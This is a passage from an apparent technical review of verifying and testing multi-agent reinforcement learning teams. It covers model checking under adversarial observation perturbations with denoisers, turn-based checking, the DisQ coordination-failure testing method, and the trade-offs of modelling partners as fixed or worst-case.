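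The case studies cover three teams of agents trained with deep Q-learning. In the first, four machines in a factory have to finish two jobs within a budget, without two of them working on the same job at the same time. In the second, three trains have to reach their stations. The third is based on the dining philosophers puzzle. Three agents at a round table share forks, and a run ends if two of them grab the same fork or one starves.

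"Adversarial" in the title refers to disturbed observations rather than hostile partners. The attack shifts each number an agent observes by up to 0.1, in a direction chosen to mislead the agent's network. As a defence, Gross and colleagues trained denoisers, networks meant to restore the original observation.

| Event | No attack | Attack | Attack and denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: jobs not finished | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
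| Factory: two machines on one job | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Factory: budget runs out | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Trains: not all arrive | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Philosophers: run ends | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.01 on the probability of running out of money, the factory team passes without the attack and fails under it. Adding the denoiser restores the original result. The denoiser harms the philosophers, however, because the probability that their run ends rises from 0 to 1 when it is added, even without an attack.

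The attack is itself a fixed opponent, because Gross and colleagues used a single method of disturbing the observations. Another disturbance of the same size might do more damage, so the 0.1 for the budget is the result for one attacker. To get an upper bound, they would have to compute the maximum over all disturbances within the limits.

Fixing the agents' policies made the factory model small enough to check. The full MDP has about 10 million states and 2 billion transitions, and Storm ran out of memory while computing the maximum probability of finishing the jobs. The Markov chain for the team's fixed policies has 11,629 states for this requirement, although building it took 2 hours and 20 minutes. For the trains, both the MDP and the chain were small enough to check, and the trained team arrives with probability 0.99, which equals the maximum for the whole MDP.

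*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025; first presented in 2023) applies the same idea to games in which agents take turns. Only one agent acts in each state, so the chain needs only that agent's choice there.

A probability computed from a Markov chain that models several agents describes the agents as a group. Suppose two trained players face each other in a duel, and the second wins with probability 0.6. A requirement that the second player win with probability at most 0.5 would fail against this opponent but might hold against a better one.

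Taking turns also keeps the number of actions in each state small. With simultaneous moves, Gross and colleagues could check up to 18 philosophers. Each philosopher has two actions, so with 18 of them the program has to consider 262,144 joint actions in every state while building the chain. If the philosophers took turns, each state would offer only two actions. Gross reports that the turn-based method scales better than checking the whole model.

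For policies that output probabilities, Gross and colleagues use greedy extraction, which keeps only the most probable action in each state. A chain that kept every action the policy might sample, like those of Gross and Spieker, would take a lot of computation for a team that moves simultaneously, because it would have to include every combination of actions the agents might draw.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) turned from model checking to testing in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their method, DisQ, compares the agents' highest Q-values at each possible starting state. These values estimate the total reward to come, so they should be similar for agents that share a reward. If one agent's value is 100 and another's is 20, the agents may be about to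 work against each other. DisQ runs the agents only from starting states where the difference exceeds a threshold. In most of the configurations they tried, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone.

Each failure DisQ finds occurs in a real run of the fixed team. But passing the tests gives no upper bound on the probability of failure, and the method misses disagreements that arise only later in a run.

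### Fixed or worst-case partners

Fixed partners are the right model when the same organisation trains, deploys and maintains the whole team. The factory's four machines, for example, will work only with each other. Checking one of them against worst-case partners would be pointless, because two of the other three could immediately start on the same job and the machine being checked could not prevent it. The worst-case probability of a collision would be close to 1 however well that machine had learned its task.

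A worst-case verdict can also hide differences that matter to an engineer choosing between two versions of a car. Suppose sounding the horn raises the share of drivers who yield from 95% to 99%. The car that always goes then collides with probability 0.05 without the horn and 0.01 with it. A worst-case driver never yields, even when the car sounds its horn, so both versions have a worst-case collision probability of 1.

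It is safer to assume worst-case partners when partners can change. The car that passes verification with a collision probability of 0.05 has a collision probability of 0.15 in a town where drivers yield 85% of the time. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a defence that works against a known opponent can collapse when the opponents are retrained.

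Training an opponent to do harm takes less computation than solving for the worst possible one, but it gives only a lower bound on the damage an opponent could do. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) checked an agent against several moving adversaries in a grid. An adversary that could learn did more harm than the ones that could not, and the agent was not safe in any of the four scenarios. Even if the agent had passed all four, a better adversary might still have beaten it.

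Checking each agent separately would avoid both the large joint model and the need to choose which partners to assume. Marzari and colleagues define a version of this for cooperative teams, in which the team fails if any one of its agents can take an unsafe action. They leave open when such checks guarantee the team's safety. At the junction, the checks do not guarantee it, because going is harmless if the other car yields. The danger arises when both cars have learned to go, and a separate list of unsafe actions for each car cannot express that combination. Marzari and colleagues add that strategic opponents change both what a guarantee means and how hard it is to compute.

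An engineer who models partners as fixed can repeat the check when one changes. For the factory, a new chain takes a few hours of computing. This works for software updates that the engineer knows about, but people change their habits without notice. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops tests that run during play and detect when players stop following a specified policy. Such a test would alert the engineer that the old verdict no longer applies.

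A monitor needs to see drivers fail to yield, though, and the car that always goes crashes each time one does. If drivers began to yield only 80% of the time, the car would crash about four times in 20 encounters, instead of the one crash the old model predicted. A more cautious car could slow down, watch the other driver and count failures to yield without crashing. Monitoring therefore suits agents that can survive the first few times another agent departs from its modelled behaviour.

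A worst-case analysis can still give a useful verdict if the model puts physical limits on other vehicles. Suppose crossing the junction takes 4 seconds and no vehicle on the road can exceed 30 metres per second. If the car enters only when every other vehicle is more than 120 metres away, none can reach it before it has crossed. The collision probability is then 0 for every driver within the model's speed limit, so there is no need to estimate how likely drivers are to yield. However, the car waits longer, and on a busy road it might never get across.
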